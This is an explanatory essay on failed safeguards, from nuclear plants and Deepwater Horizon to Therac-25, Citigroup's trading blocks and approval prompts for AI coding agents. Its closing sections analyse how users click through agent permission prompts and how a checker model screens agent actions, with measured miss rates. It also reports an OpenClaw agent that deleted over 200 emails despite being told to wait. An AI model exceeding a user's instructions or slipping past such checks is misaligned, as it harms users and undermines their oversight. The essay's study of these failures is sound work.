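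The two scram breakers at Salem Unit 1 did not fail independently, which greatly affects how often they need testing. In *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, an NRC memorandum written a week after the second failure, Houston (1983) calculated how often to test the breakers to meet a goal of 0.003% unavailability. Assuming independent failures, and using 21 failures of single breakers in 220 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), Houston arrived at a test about every 35 days. Treating the pair as a single system that had failed once in 250 reactor-years shortened the interval to 6 days.

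Salem had been testing each breaker about every 62 days. Under the second method, that interval gives an unavailability of 0.034%, about eleven times the goal. Houston warned that both models might be grossly oversimplified. The second is also based on a single failure, and some people would have counted Salem as two failures.

Testing has risks that the formula leaves out. A test can wear out the part, and someone may forget to put the equipment back in service afterwards. The plant offered to test the shunt trip every week, but Houston thought this might do more harm than good. The staff had already listed frequent operation among the possible causes of the breakers' wear. They settled on monthly tests, further tests before each startup, and measurements every six months of the force needed to open each breaker.

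The formula also assumes that a fault stays until somebody finds it. Salem's breakers opened properly during real shutdowns on 20 February and stuck two days later. A part that sticks only sometimes can pass a test and fail the next time it is needed, so testing has to be combined with maintenance that removes the cause.

### Fukushima's isolation condenser

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, had two isolation condensers, which cooled the reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor rose into pipes inside a tank of water, where it condensed and flowed back to the reactor by gravity. The water in the tank slowly boiled, and its steam escaped through vents in the wall of the building. The condensers needed electricity only to work their valves.

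INPO (2012), an American industry body, described the Fukushima Daiichi plant as being in good condition on the morning of 11 March 2011, with well-maintained equipment. When the earthquake struck that afternoon, the reactors shut down automatically and both of Unit 1's condensers started within minutes. They cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators closed the valves to stay within the cooling-rate limit, then used one condenser on and off. It happened to be off when the tsunami flooded the plant's generators and batteries. The loss of power also closed the valves by triggering a circuit meant to respond to a broken pipe.

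In the chapter *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* of its interim report, the Japanese government's investigation committee found that none of the operators on shift had used the condensers before the day of the accident. Some had heard from older colleagues that a working condenser blew out steam with a tremendous roar. With the instruments dead, they had little else to tell them whether the condensers were working.

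Shortly after six in the evening, some indicator lights came back on and showed that valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam, but it soon stopped. Fearing that the tank had run dry, they closed a valve again, although the tank still held plenty of water. Managers in the site's emergency centre did not learn that the condenser was off, and believed it was cooling the reactor until about midnight, by which time the core was badly damaged.

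The committee concluded that this mistake delayed efforts to pump in water by other means and to relieve pressure in the containment, the vessel around the reactor. It also criticised the managers and TEPCO, the plant's operator, for not understanding the condenser well enough. The Japanese parliament's inquiry likewise thought that better knowledge, training and inspection would have allowed a more effective response (National Diet of Japan, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*).

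Some American plants of similar age also have isolation condensers, including Nine Mile Point Unit 1 in New York and Dresden in Illinois. About every five years, their licences require a test of how much heat the condenser can remove, so staff have to run it with steam from the reactor. The people present also see and hear what a working condenser does. Only a few crews may be on duty for any one test, but they can describe it to the others from experience.

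Lack of practice explains only part of the disaster. A working condenser would still have needed more water within hours, and two other reactors at the site melted down even though their different cooling systems ran for longer. The plant's main weakness was that one flood could cut off almost all its power. Still, a crew that recognised the problem at Unit 1 in the first hour would have had more time to bring in fire engines.

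One of Fukushima Daiichi's better safeguards came from an earlier scare. In 2007 an earthquake badly damaged the building meant to house the emergency centre at another TEPCO plant, and staff had to start their response outdoors. TEPCO then put up an earthquake-resistant building at Fukushima Daiichi, and managers directed the 2011 accident response from it.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

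The accident at Three Mile Island, on 28 March 1979, began with a minor fault. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically, as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water and cut the flow. About half the core melted, though very little radiation escaped.

Many of the reforms that followed therefore dealt with people. The NRC stationed at least two resident inspectors at each site, required plants to report serious events immediately, and kept its own emergency centre staffed around the clock. Within about a year of the accident, the industry set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to NEI's *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants*, INPO accredits training programmes, inspects sites and shares lessons between plants.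 Its inspection teams include staff from rival companies, who know where to look for problems.

The number of unplanned shutdowns then fell a great deal:

- The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry lobby, counted almost 90% fewer unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1995 than in 1980, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996).
- The NRC counted about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985 and reported that the average number had fallen nearly tenfold by 2007.
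- In the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003), automatic shutdowns fell from about 4 per reactor-year in 1983 to 0.5 from 1997 onwards.

Most of these figures start after the accident, so they cannot show whether the decline began before it. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) addressed this in *Learning by Accident* by statistically modeling a running plant's risk of an unplanned outage, and found that the risk fell after Three Mile Island. They used outages as a rough measure of safety because most begin with an unplanned scram, which puts severe stress on equipment.

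A fall in shutdowns mainly means that plants need their safeguards less often. The evidence that the safeguards work is thinner but encouraging. The NRC adopted a rule on shutdown system failures in 1984. Its later review found no complete failure since then and estimated that the systems had become about ten times more reliable. Complete failures are so rare that this estimate depends on a model built from the failure rates of parts, and the estimated failure rate ranged from about 2 to 57 per million demands. Problems with circuit breakers continued. The search for new faults also continued, because longer use of fuel had caused some control rods to go in slowly or not all the way.

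Even with those doubts, this is a success. The rate of demands fell by a factor of eight, and the safeguard probably also improved. If both estimates are right, the risk of a disturbance without a working shutdown fell by a factor of about 80.

### Fear, accidents and money

Public fear alone was not enough to produce adequate safeguards against failed reactor shutdowns. Regulators first worried about such failures in the late 1960s and took a formal position in 1973. The NRC told Biden that reactor manufacturers had objected that the changes cost too much for such an unlikely event. Years of competing studies followed. Even after Three Mile Island, most of the 39 public comments on the NRC's proposals favoured either no rule or the utilities' version. Lochbaum (2018), in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, notes that the rule came only after shutdown systems had failed again, in June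 1980 and at Salem. A new draft was about 95% complete when Salem's breakers stuck, so the failures there did more to strengthen the rule than to create it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is harder to credit to voters, because the companies set it up themselves and had good financial reasons to do so. The owner of Three Mile Island lost a nearly new reactor and faced a cleanup that cost about $1 billion. The NRC also ordered other reactors of the same make to shut down for changes, so companies that had done nothing wrong lost money. Since 1975, federal law had required all reactor owners to share the cost of damages from a large accident at any plant. Each company could therefore lose money through a competitor's carelessness, whereas companies usually benefit from a competitor's mistakes. The industry's insurer later took INPO's ratings into account when setting premiums.

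Companies also had a financial reason to prevent unplanned shutdowns, because a plant that shuts down unexpectedly stops selling electricity. In 1995, when unplanned shutdowns were down by almost 90%, American plants ran at a record share of their capacity. Companies had much less reason to spend money on a breaker that might never have to open in an emergency. This may be why INPO's existence did not prevent the breaker failure at Salem, where the breakers went without preventive maintenance for three years after INPO was founded. According to NUTAC, a committee of representatives from 56 utilities, its members worked out a common system for handling manufacturers' instructions after Salem, with INPO's support.

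Fear did contribute to these costs. If the public had been indifferent, an accident in Pennsylvania would have done less harm to a utility in California, and regulators would have found it harder to close plants. The accident made it possible for executives to calculate the losses that public fear could cause, and they then paid for inspections.

Japan's citizens were frightened too, and the country had a more painful history with radiation than any other. But the parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima accident found that TEPCO's fear of its opponents sometimes made protection worse. The company resisted new safety rules partly because they would have interfered with running its plants, and partly because accepting them might have weakened its position in lawsuits.

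## Alarms and the blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon

Americans who worried about offshore oil mainly feared spills. In January 1969 a well blew out under a platform off Santa Barbara, California, and released roughly 80,000 to 100,000 barrels. National television showed blackened beaches and dying seabirds. Twenty years later the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 260,000 barrels.

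Both spills led to lasting protections, but most of these concerned where companies could drill and who paid for a spill. California stopped leasing its coastal waters to oil companies after the Santa Barbara spill, and Congress barred new federal leases off much of the American coast from the early 1980s until 2008. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which made polluters pay for cleanup and taxed oil to cover what they did not pay. The act also capped an offshore driller's liability for other damages at $75 million, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules.

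Some of the new law did concern equipment. The 1990 act required double hulls on tankers, and a 1978 law called for the best available and safest technology offshore where companies could afford it. A ban on drilling prevents blowouts where it applies, but most American offshore drilling took place in the Gulf of Mexico, where it stayed legal. In April 2010, no federal rule required a rig like the Deepwater Horizon to have an automatic system for sealing its well in an emergency. The rig had one anyway, but no rule required anyone to test it.

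### Alarms that did not wake the crew

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean. On 20 April 2010 its crew was finishing a well called Macondo for the oil company BP, about 40 miles off Louisiana, when gas from the well exploded. Eleven of the 126 people aboard died, and the rig sank two days later. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, contractors violated safety rules, U.S. inquiry finds* (2011).

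In July 2010 Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that the general alarm was "inhibited". Sensors still monitored the rig for fire, explosive gas and toxic gas, but they would not set off its sirens and lights. Chris Baltimore reported for Reuters that, according to Williams, managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning" by false alarms. WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reported that Williams thought a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. Williams also said he had complained repeatedly about the setting. PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) noted that he was suing Transocean at the time. He therefore had an interest in showing that the company was careless.

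Williams also said that a supervisor had scolded him for taking a gas safety device out of bypass and putting it back into automatic operation. "The damn thing has been in bypass for five years," he recalled the supervisor saying, and "the entire fleet runs them in bypass." *Gulf oil spill* (Lin, 2010) identified the device as a valve that cut off the flow of gas. The U.S. Coast Guard (2011), which investigated the accident with the offshore drilling regulator, described it as a system that cut off electric power if the ventilation failed and gas might reach a spark. The Coast Guard's description is probably better, because its investigators had more time and evidence than a reporter writing on the day of the hearing.

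Transocean replied that the alarms worked and that the crew controlled them from the bridge. Konrad (2010), in *Critical Alarms*, also defended the practice, drawing on experience with similar systems on ships. An inhibited detector still sounded a buzzer on the bridge, where two people on watch could decide whether to wake everyone. People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, and a computer that acts on every alarm can also do harm, for example by cutting a ship's engines in a storm or closing a watertight door on someone. But Konrad conceded that the gas came too fast for the people on watch and that an automatic system could have acted sooner.

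The Coast Guard agreed that inhibited detectors still reported to the control panel, though it found that some detectors were not working at all. Several gas alarms reached the bridge. Under the rig's procedures, the crew should have sounded the general alarm once two detectors had gone off, but they did not. Nobody shut down the engines either, which could ignite gas drawn in with the air. The detectors were not set to shut the engines down automatically, and Transocean had not taught the bridge crew when to do it by hand.

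Transocean's reply was therefore largely accurate, but it described a weak safeguard. The company had replaced an automatic response with a human decision and had not prepared anyone to make it.

It is hard to know how much a faster response would have helped. Shutting down the engines at once might have prevented or delayed the explosion near the engine rooms. But the first explosion was on the drill floor, and all eleven people who died were last seen on or near it. An earlier general alarm might have given some of them time to leave, but several were trying to control the well and might have stayed.

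The rig also had an emergency disconnect that should have sealed the well and freed the rig from it. The captain did not know he had the authority to use it and asked another manager for permission. A supervisor had already pressed the button a few minutes after the explosions, but the signal never left the panel. The Coast Guard found that the crew held its fire drills at the same time every week, excused the drilling staff from them, and had never practised abandoning the rig after a blowout.

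Transocean disputed the Coast Guard's findings, pointing out that the Coast Guard had inspected the rig seven months before the accident and certified that it met all applicable marine safety standards, according to ProgramBusiness. The Coast Guard acknowledged that its examinations in 2008 and 2009 had found no safety concerns. It blamed its own rules, which required only a limited check of foreign-registered rigs. The Deepwater Horizon was registered in the Marshall Islands, whose government had left all its inspections to outside organisations.

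### How a blowout preventer seals a well

Better alarms could have saved lives, but stopping the oil depended on the rig's blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves and cutters on top of the well at the seabed.

Drillers normally keep a well full of heavy fluid, called mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas in the rock. If the pressure in the rock is greater, oil and gas enter the well. The crew then has to notice and close the preventer before much gas gets past it, because no other barrier can reliably keep a large volume of gas from reaching the rig. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2* (2014) describes the parts they could use:

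- An annular preventer squeezes a ring of rubber around whatever is in the well, or closes an empty one. The rig had two.
- A pipe ram seals the space around a drill pipe and holds back more pressure. The rig had three, but one was upside down to make testing quicker and could not hold back a well.
- A casing shear ram cuts very thick pipe but does not seal the well.
- A blind shear ram has blades that cut through the drill pipe and then seal the whole opening.

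The Board's computer simulation suggests that oil and gas began entering the well at about 8:51 p.m., after the cement at the bottom failed. The crew noticed an odd pressure reading at 9:31. At about 9:43 they closed an annular preventer, but it leaked. About four minutes later they closed at least one pipe ram, which sealed the well. But gas that had already passed the blowout preventer kept rising, and the first explosions came at about 9:49.

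The preventer had an automatic emergency function for this situation, called a deadman. It had two control units, known as the yellow pod and the blue pod, and each contained two computers. Once the crew had armed the system, it was supposed to work as follows:

1. The computers check for three conditions: no power or signals from the rig, no contact between the two pods, and no hydraulic pressure from the rig.
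2. If all three are present, each computer turns on its own battery power and sends a command to open a valve.
3. The valve releases pressurised fluid from bottles on the preventer.
4. The fluid drives the blades of the blind shear ram through the pipe, and the ram seals the well.

Any one of the four computers could do this alone. The explosions probably created all three conditions by cutting the lines to the rig.

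### Two bad pods and a bent pipe

After engineers recovered and tested the preventer, the Board found faults in both pods. In the blue pod, bad wiring gave a false signal that the rig's power had failed. The pod therefore began checking for a loss of hydraulic pressure and kept doing so until its 27-volt battery died, sometime before the night of the accident.

In the yellow pod, someone had miswired the valve that controlled the blind shear ram. The valve had two electric coils, so that if one failed, the other could still open it. The miswiring made the coils' magnetic fields cancel each other out when both had power, which kept the valve shut. But a 9-volt battery in one of the pod's computers had probably failed too, so only one coil received power and the valve opened. The rig's emergency system therefore probably worked that night by chance.

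The emergency system then closed the blades on a bent drill pipe. The crew's one successful attempt to close the well, using the pipe ram, had made the pressure inside the pipe much higher than the pressure around it. The Board calculated that this difference could have made the pipe buckle, leaving part of it beyond the edge of the blades. The blades squeezed and punctured the pipe without cutting all the way through, and oil began to flow again.

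That sequence is the Board's best explanation, but the Board did not claim to have ruled out every alternative. Earlier investigators, most of whom lacked the Board's test results, had questioned whether the deadman worked that night. The ram might have closed only on 22 April, when an underwater robot triggered a different emergency function.

The blind shear ram was also too weak to reliably cut the 6⅝-inch pipe that the crew used for most of the drilling at Macondo, according to guidance that its manufacturer, Cameron, had published in 2007. At least one senior supervisor knew this. Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe with the casing shear ram and then close the blind shear ram, but the deadman was not programmed to do this. For much of the project, the crew therefore could not have relied on the deadman even if all its wiring and batteries had been sound. The pipe in the preventer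 on 20 April was narrower, so the ram's limit did not cause the failure that day.

### What the tests could not find

BP and Transocean tested parts of the preventer every week, as regulations required. To test the blind shear ram, the crew could close it at low pressure with no pipe inside. The deadman closed the ram at high pressure through a different valve, the miswired one. The preventer could therefore pass every weekly test without anyone learning whether that valve would open.

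Neither regulations nor the industry's recommended practices called for testing the deadman itself. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had reason to know this was a problem. In 2003 it had commissioned a study from West Engineering Services, which warned that "there are no means to verify functionality of the deadman system" and that the first sign of a fault would be a failure when the system was needed.

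Even a test of the complete deadman could have missed the faults. The ram would close if just one of the four computers worked, so the crew would see a successful test. If each pod had a 10% chance of a hidden fault, independent of the other, both would be faulty only 1% of the time. The other 99% of systems would pass the test, but about 18% of those would have only one working pod. After the accident, regulators required tests of the deadman, but not separate tests of each computer. The Board concluded in 2014 that companies could still be sending preventers with the same faults to the seabed.

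Tests that would have caught both faults already existed. Cameron's factory procedure checked each computer separately, and neither the blue pod's wiring nor the yellow pod's valve could have passed it. In 2002 Transocean had told its own staff to test rebuilt valves by powering both coils at once, which would have exposed the wiring error in the yellow pod's valve. The Board found no record that anyone tested the valve this way. Cameron also wanted preventers inspected and recertified every three to five years, but the Coast Guard found that Transocean had not done this for more than ten years.

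### The rules after 2010

The disaster drew national attention and gave the government a reason to fix such problems. In May 2010 it began to break up the Minerals Management Service, partly because the agency had both regulated drilling and collected revenue from it. Leasing and safety eventually went to separate bureaus. In October 2010 regulators required a deadman on every rig that, like the Deepwater Horizon, holds its position with thrusters. They believed all such rigs already had one, so the new requirement to test it probably mattered more.

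Congress was slower to act. In September 2011, Coles reported for PBS that it had not yet passed a law to reform the industry's practices, and that legislators blamed the wait for the final investigation report. The new safety bureau issued the main rule on blowout preventers and well control in April 2016, six years after the explosion. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026), the rule consolidated the requirements, adopted ten newer industry standards and required companies to monitor wells in real time.

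The Trump administration relaxed the 2016 rule in May 2019. The Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) said this would remove "unnecessary regulatory burdens" while maintaining safety. Most of the rule survived, but the changes affected areas such as well design, cementing and real-time monitoring. By then, the bureau had granted 1,700 waivers from the rule, according to press reports that the Harvard programme cites. Environmental groups sued in June.

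In August 2023, under President Biden, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement said its own 2019 revision had "weakened certain safety provisions". It reversed some of the 2019 changes and required blowout preventers to be able at all times to close and seal a well against the highest pressure expected there.

Within weeks of Trump's return to office in January 2025, the interior secretary ordered a review of the 2023 rule. The resulting proposal, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), would make modest changes. Companies would have 120 days to start investigating a preventer failure, up from 90. They would submit fewer duplicate reports, and would keep their independent inspectors' qualifications on file, submitting them only if the bureau asked. The bureau expected no harm to safety and argued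 that the extra time would help companies avoid raising a preventer to the surface too early.

It estimated that the whole industry would save about $43,000 a year. That is trivial for companies that drill in deep water, so saving money is a weak reason for the change. The potential harm is probably small too, but a prompt investigation is one of the few ways to learn that other rigs may have the same fault.

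A larger change came in July 2026, when the interior secretary merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, blamed the 2010 disaster mainly on companies' mistakes and called the separate bureaus wasteful. It kept revenue collection in a separate office and left all existing safety rules in force. Newsday reported that environmental groups objected that the old agency had been too close to the industry. Some members of Congress had apparently not heard of the plan when it came up that April, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026), an article reposted by Rep. Huffman's office.

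In August 2026 the administration also proposed loosening the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including those on real-time monitoring of blowout preventers and on rigs that can drill a relief well. Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*, notes that in 2016 President Obama had withdrawn most of the same waters from future leasing. The government had responded to a disaster partly by restricting where companies could drill, as it did after Santa Barbara.

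Fading public attention explains only part of this history. Attention probably fell for most of the period, yet the government tightened the rules in 2016 and again in 2023. The timing of the revisions matches changes of president more closely. Lower attention made it easier for each new administration to revise the rules without much public argument. The basic requirement for a deadman remained through all these revisions, which fits Downs's view that programmes created at the height of public concern tend to last. The separate safety bureau lasted just under fifteen years.

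## Warnings that users click through, from Therac-25 to AI agents

On the Deepwater Horizon, managers silenced alarms so that false ones would not wake the crew. A warning can also stay switched on and protect nobody, because users have learned to dismiss it with a keypress and continue working. An inspector would find nothing wrong with the equipment. The failure is in the last of the four links, which requires people to act on the safeguard in time.

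### Software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Eleven were in use in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government files.

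The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then weakened the X-rays and evened them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, the patient received an enormous dose.

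Manufacturers had traditionally used interlocks to prevent this. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that kept the beam off when something was wrong. For the Therac-25, AECL left out some of this hardware and had the software do the checking. One programmer wrote the software, reusing code from older models. AECL's 1983 safety analysis ignored programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion and gave no reason for the number.

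The Therac-20 had one of the same programming errors as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class started. The physicist Frank Borger traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of correcting their typing. The error was only a nuisance there because the Therac-20's hardware kept the beam off, but it killed two people treated with the Therac-25 in Texas.

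### The "P" key

When the Therac-25 detected a fault, it either suspended treatment, which forced the operator to reset the whole machine, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could press "P", for "proceed", to continue with the same settings. The machine allowed this five times before it suspended treatment. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain.

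Pauses were frequent and nearly always harmless. A therapist at one clinic reported that one type of malfunction occurred an average of 40 times on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the Therac-25 stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator kept pressing "P" until the machine suspended treatment. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. She died of her cancer that November. If she had lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose.

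In March 1986, a Therac-25 operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She quickly corrected it and started the beam. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time. The screen therefore showed the right treatment while the beam kept the strength meant for X-rays. The machine paused with "Malfunction 54" and wrongly indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, and she pressed "P" to continue. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting off the table when the beam hit him again. He died of the overdose five months later.

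Three weeks after that accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and got the same message. This time the intercom worked, so she heard a loud noise and rushed in. The patient was moaning for help, but the first burst had already given him a fatal dose.

Habit alone does not explain that death. The warning came after the harm, so even the most attentive operator could not have used it to prevent the first dose. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue" and put more weight on the unsafe design of the whole system. They are right about the first dose in each accident, but pressing "P" probably added to the overdose in at least three of the six cases. The habit of treating malfunctions as routine also helped to hide the danger. In Hamilton, staff treated six more patients on the machine that day.

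The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, came from a different error. The software used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable, and any value except zero meant "check". The counter could hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command at that moment, with the turntable in the wrong position. The machine paused, the operator pressed "P", and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The patient, who was already terminally ill, died in April of complications related to the overdose. The two remaining patients survived. One, in Georgia, lost a breast and the use of an arm. The other, an earlier patient at Yakima, had scarring and a minor disability.

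In November 1985, after the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation protection bureau told AECL to make the machine suspend treatment after a dose-rate malfunction, instead of letting the operator proceed with the "P" key. It also asked for a device, independent of the computer, to check the turntable's position. AECL only lowered the limit on how often an operator could proceed, from five times to three. The device would probably have prevented the 1987 overdose, but AECL did not fit it. AECL had also told hospitals that its repair made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". Staff at Yakima later gave that figure as one reason they had not suspected an overdose in their first injured patient.

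In February 1987, American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. The final repair plan included a circuit that would shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, an independent interlock on the turntable, and a full suspension of treatment after any dose-related interruption. Leveson and Turner give most of the credit for these changes to the hospitals that used the machine, whose staff found the faults and forced AECL to respond. Public alarm had little to do with the changes, although the accidents reached *People* magazine and national television.

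### 711 warnings at Citigroup

Citigroup's trading arm in London limited orders with hard blocks, which cancelled an order outright, and soft blocks, which produced a warning that the trader could override. On 2 May 2022 a typing mistake tested both. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

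According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for dollar value. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. A price feed had failed that morning and the software substituted a price of −1, so the one field that the trader checked showed minus 58 million, which looked about right.

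At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with 65 hard blocks and 646 soft ones shown together (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). Only 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override every soft block without looking at the rest, and did. The most useful warning, that the whole basket exceeded a limit of $100 million, was at the bottom, and it gave no value for the basket because the price feed had failed. A final box did show the total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

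The hard blocks had by then stopped $248 billion of the basket, and the 646 soft warnings stopped none of it. The firm's trading system rejected another $7 billion and suspended $163 billion after selling began. At 9:10 the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled what was left. The firm had already sold $1.4 billion of shares, an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%, and Citigroup had lost $48 million.

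Other staff who were supposed to be watching had 284 alerts about unusually large orders on their screens, but they were busy answering clients' questions about the market's fall and did not connect it with their own firm. A separate team's software had filtered out most of the relevant alerts. That team emailed about the problem twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one there eleven days after the incident, so it can't have been difficult to install.

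The firm also knew, or should have known, that its traders clicked through warnings. According to the PRA, internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks. That November, a trader closed the same kind of pop-up when it was warning of a real fault, and explained that traders saw it often. The loss was small that time.

### Approval prompts for AI agents

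An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task by itself, for example by running commands on the user's computer. A bad command can delete files or send private data to a stranger. Many agents therefore stop and ask the user for approval.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the frontier AI developer Anthropic, originally asked for permission before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative". Users could avoid the prompts by approving whole classes of command in advance, clicking "don't ask again", or using a setting with "dangerously" in its name that skips every prompt.

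Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. In the sessions where prompts appeared, users approved 97% of them. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate.

Most commands are harmless, so users who approve nearly all of them are not necessarily careless. Some evidence also suggests that experienced users supervise differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which such users let the agent run without approving each step but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. The Decoder, reporting on the same research, thought the increase was not large. Users also pay attention when a question seems worth answering. They rejected 39%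 of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

An experiment gives better evidence about the individual prompts. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code on practice projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers caught the command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

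### What constant asking costs

Suppose that 1 request in 500 is harmful, and a user spends 30 seconds reviewing each of 1,000 requests. The review takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, and a user who never makes a mistake catches two harmful requests on average. That user would also approve 99.8% of requests, which is more than Claude Code's users approve in practice.

Few people could keep that up. At the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's experiment, a user would catch one harmful request for about every 3,700 requests and miss about six others.

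The trouble is that so few of the interruptions matter. Let *h* be the share of actions that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful actions that a safeguard stops to question, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it also stops. The share of interruptions that are justified is then

*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

If the agent asks about everything, *c* and *f* both equal 1, and the formula reduces to *h*. In the example, only 0.2% of the prompts are justified. A user who sees 499 unjustified prompts for every real danger will reasonably stop reading them.

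Public fear can make users more likely to click through warnings. Designers who are worried, or who expect blame after an accident, tend to ask users to approve more kinds of action. If most of the added prompts concern harmless actions, any given prompt is less likely to matter, and users pay less attention to all of them. Adding an interlock doesn't make the other interlocks less effective, because they don't compete for anyone's attention.

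### Screening by software

Anthropic responded by having a second AI model check the agent's actions and block the dangerous ones. The agent then usually looks for a safer way to do the job. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in. Anthropic tested an early version of the checker on its own employees' work and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

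At those rates, in the example of 1,000 actions, the checker wrongly blocks about four harmless actions and catches 1.7 of the two harmful ones on average. Nearly 30% of its interruptions are justified, compared with 0.2% when the agent asks about everything. A person could review the six or so blocked actions in about three minutes. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

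In the experiment with planted commands, a later version blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar option that passes final approval to a separate reviewing agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

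So fewer prompts may well protect the typical user better. The experiment is the strongest evidence for this, but the testers' own files were not at risk, and they might have read more carefully if they had been. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work.

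Anthropic was also judging its own product, and it had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. At business customers that adopted auto mode, people who used it completed about 25% more code changes. Like Anthropic, AECL replaced an older safeguard with software and cited impressive numbers to support the software. An important difference is that AECL assumed its failure rates, while Anthropic measured some of its own and published the unfavourable ones.

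Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews each action, and both of its articles still recommend human review where mistakes would have very serious consequences. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checker had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" some work might seem to permit overwriting its history. Later versions also block some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally to do them. This is much closer to Citigroup's hard blocks than to its pop-up.

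### When "stop" does not work

Whatever does the screening, users also need a way to override an agent that is already doing damage. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's AI laboratory, found that hers did not work when she was trying OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, on her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she told it to suggest what to delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 messages from her real one.

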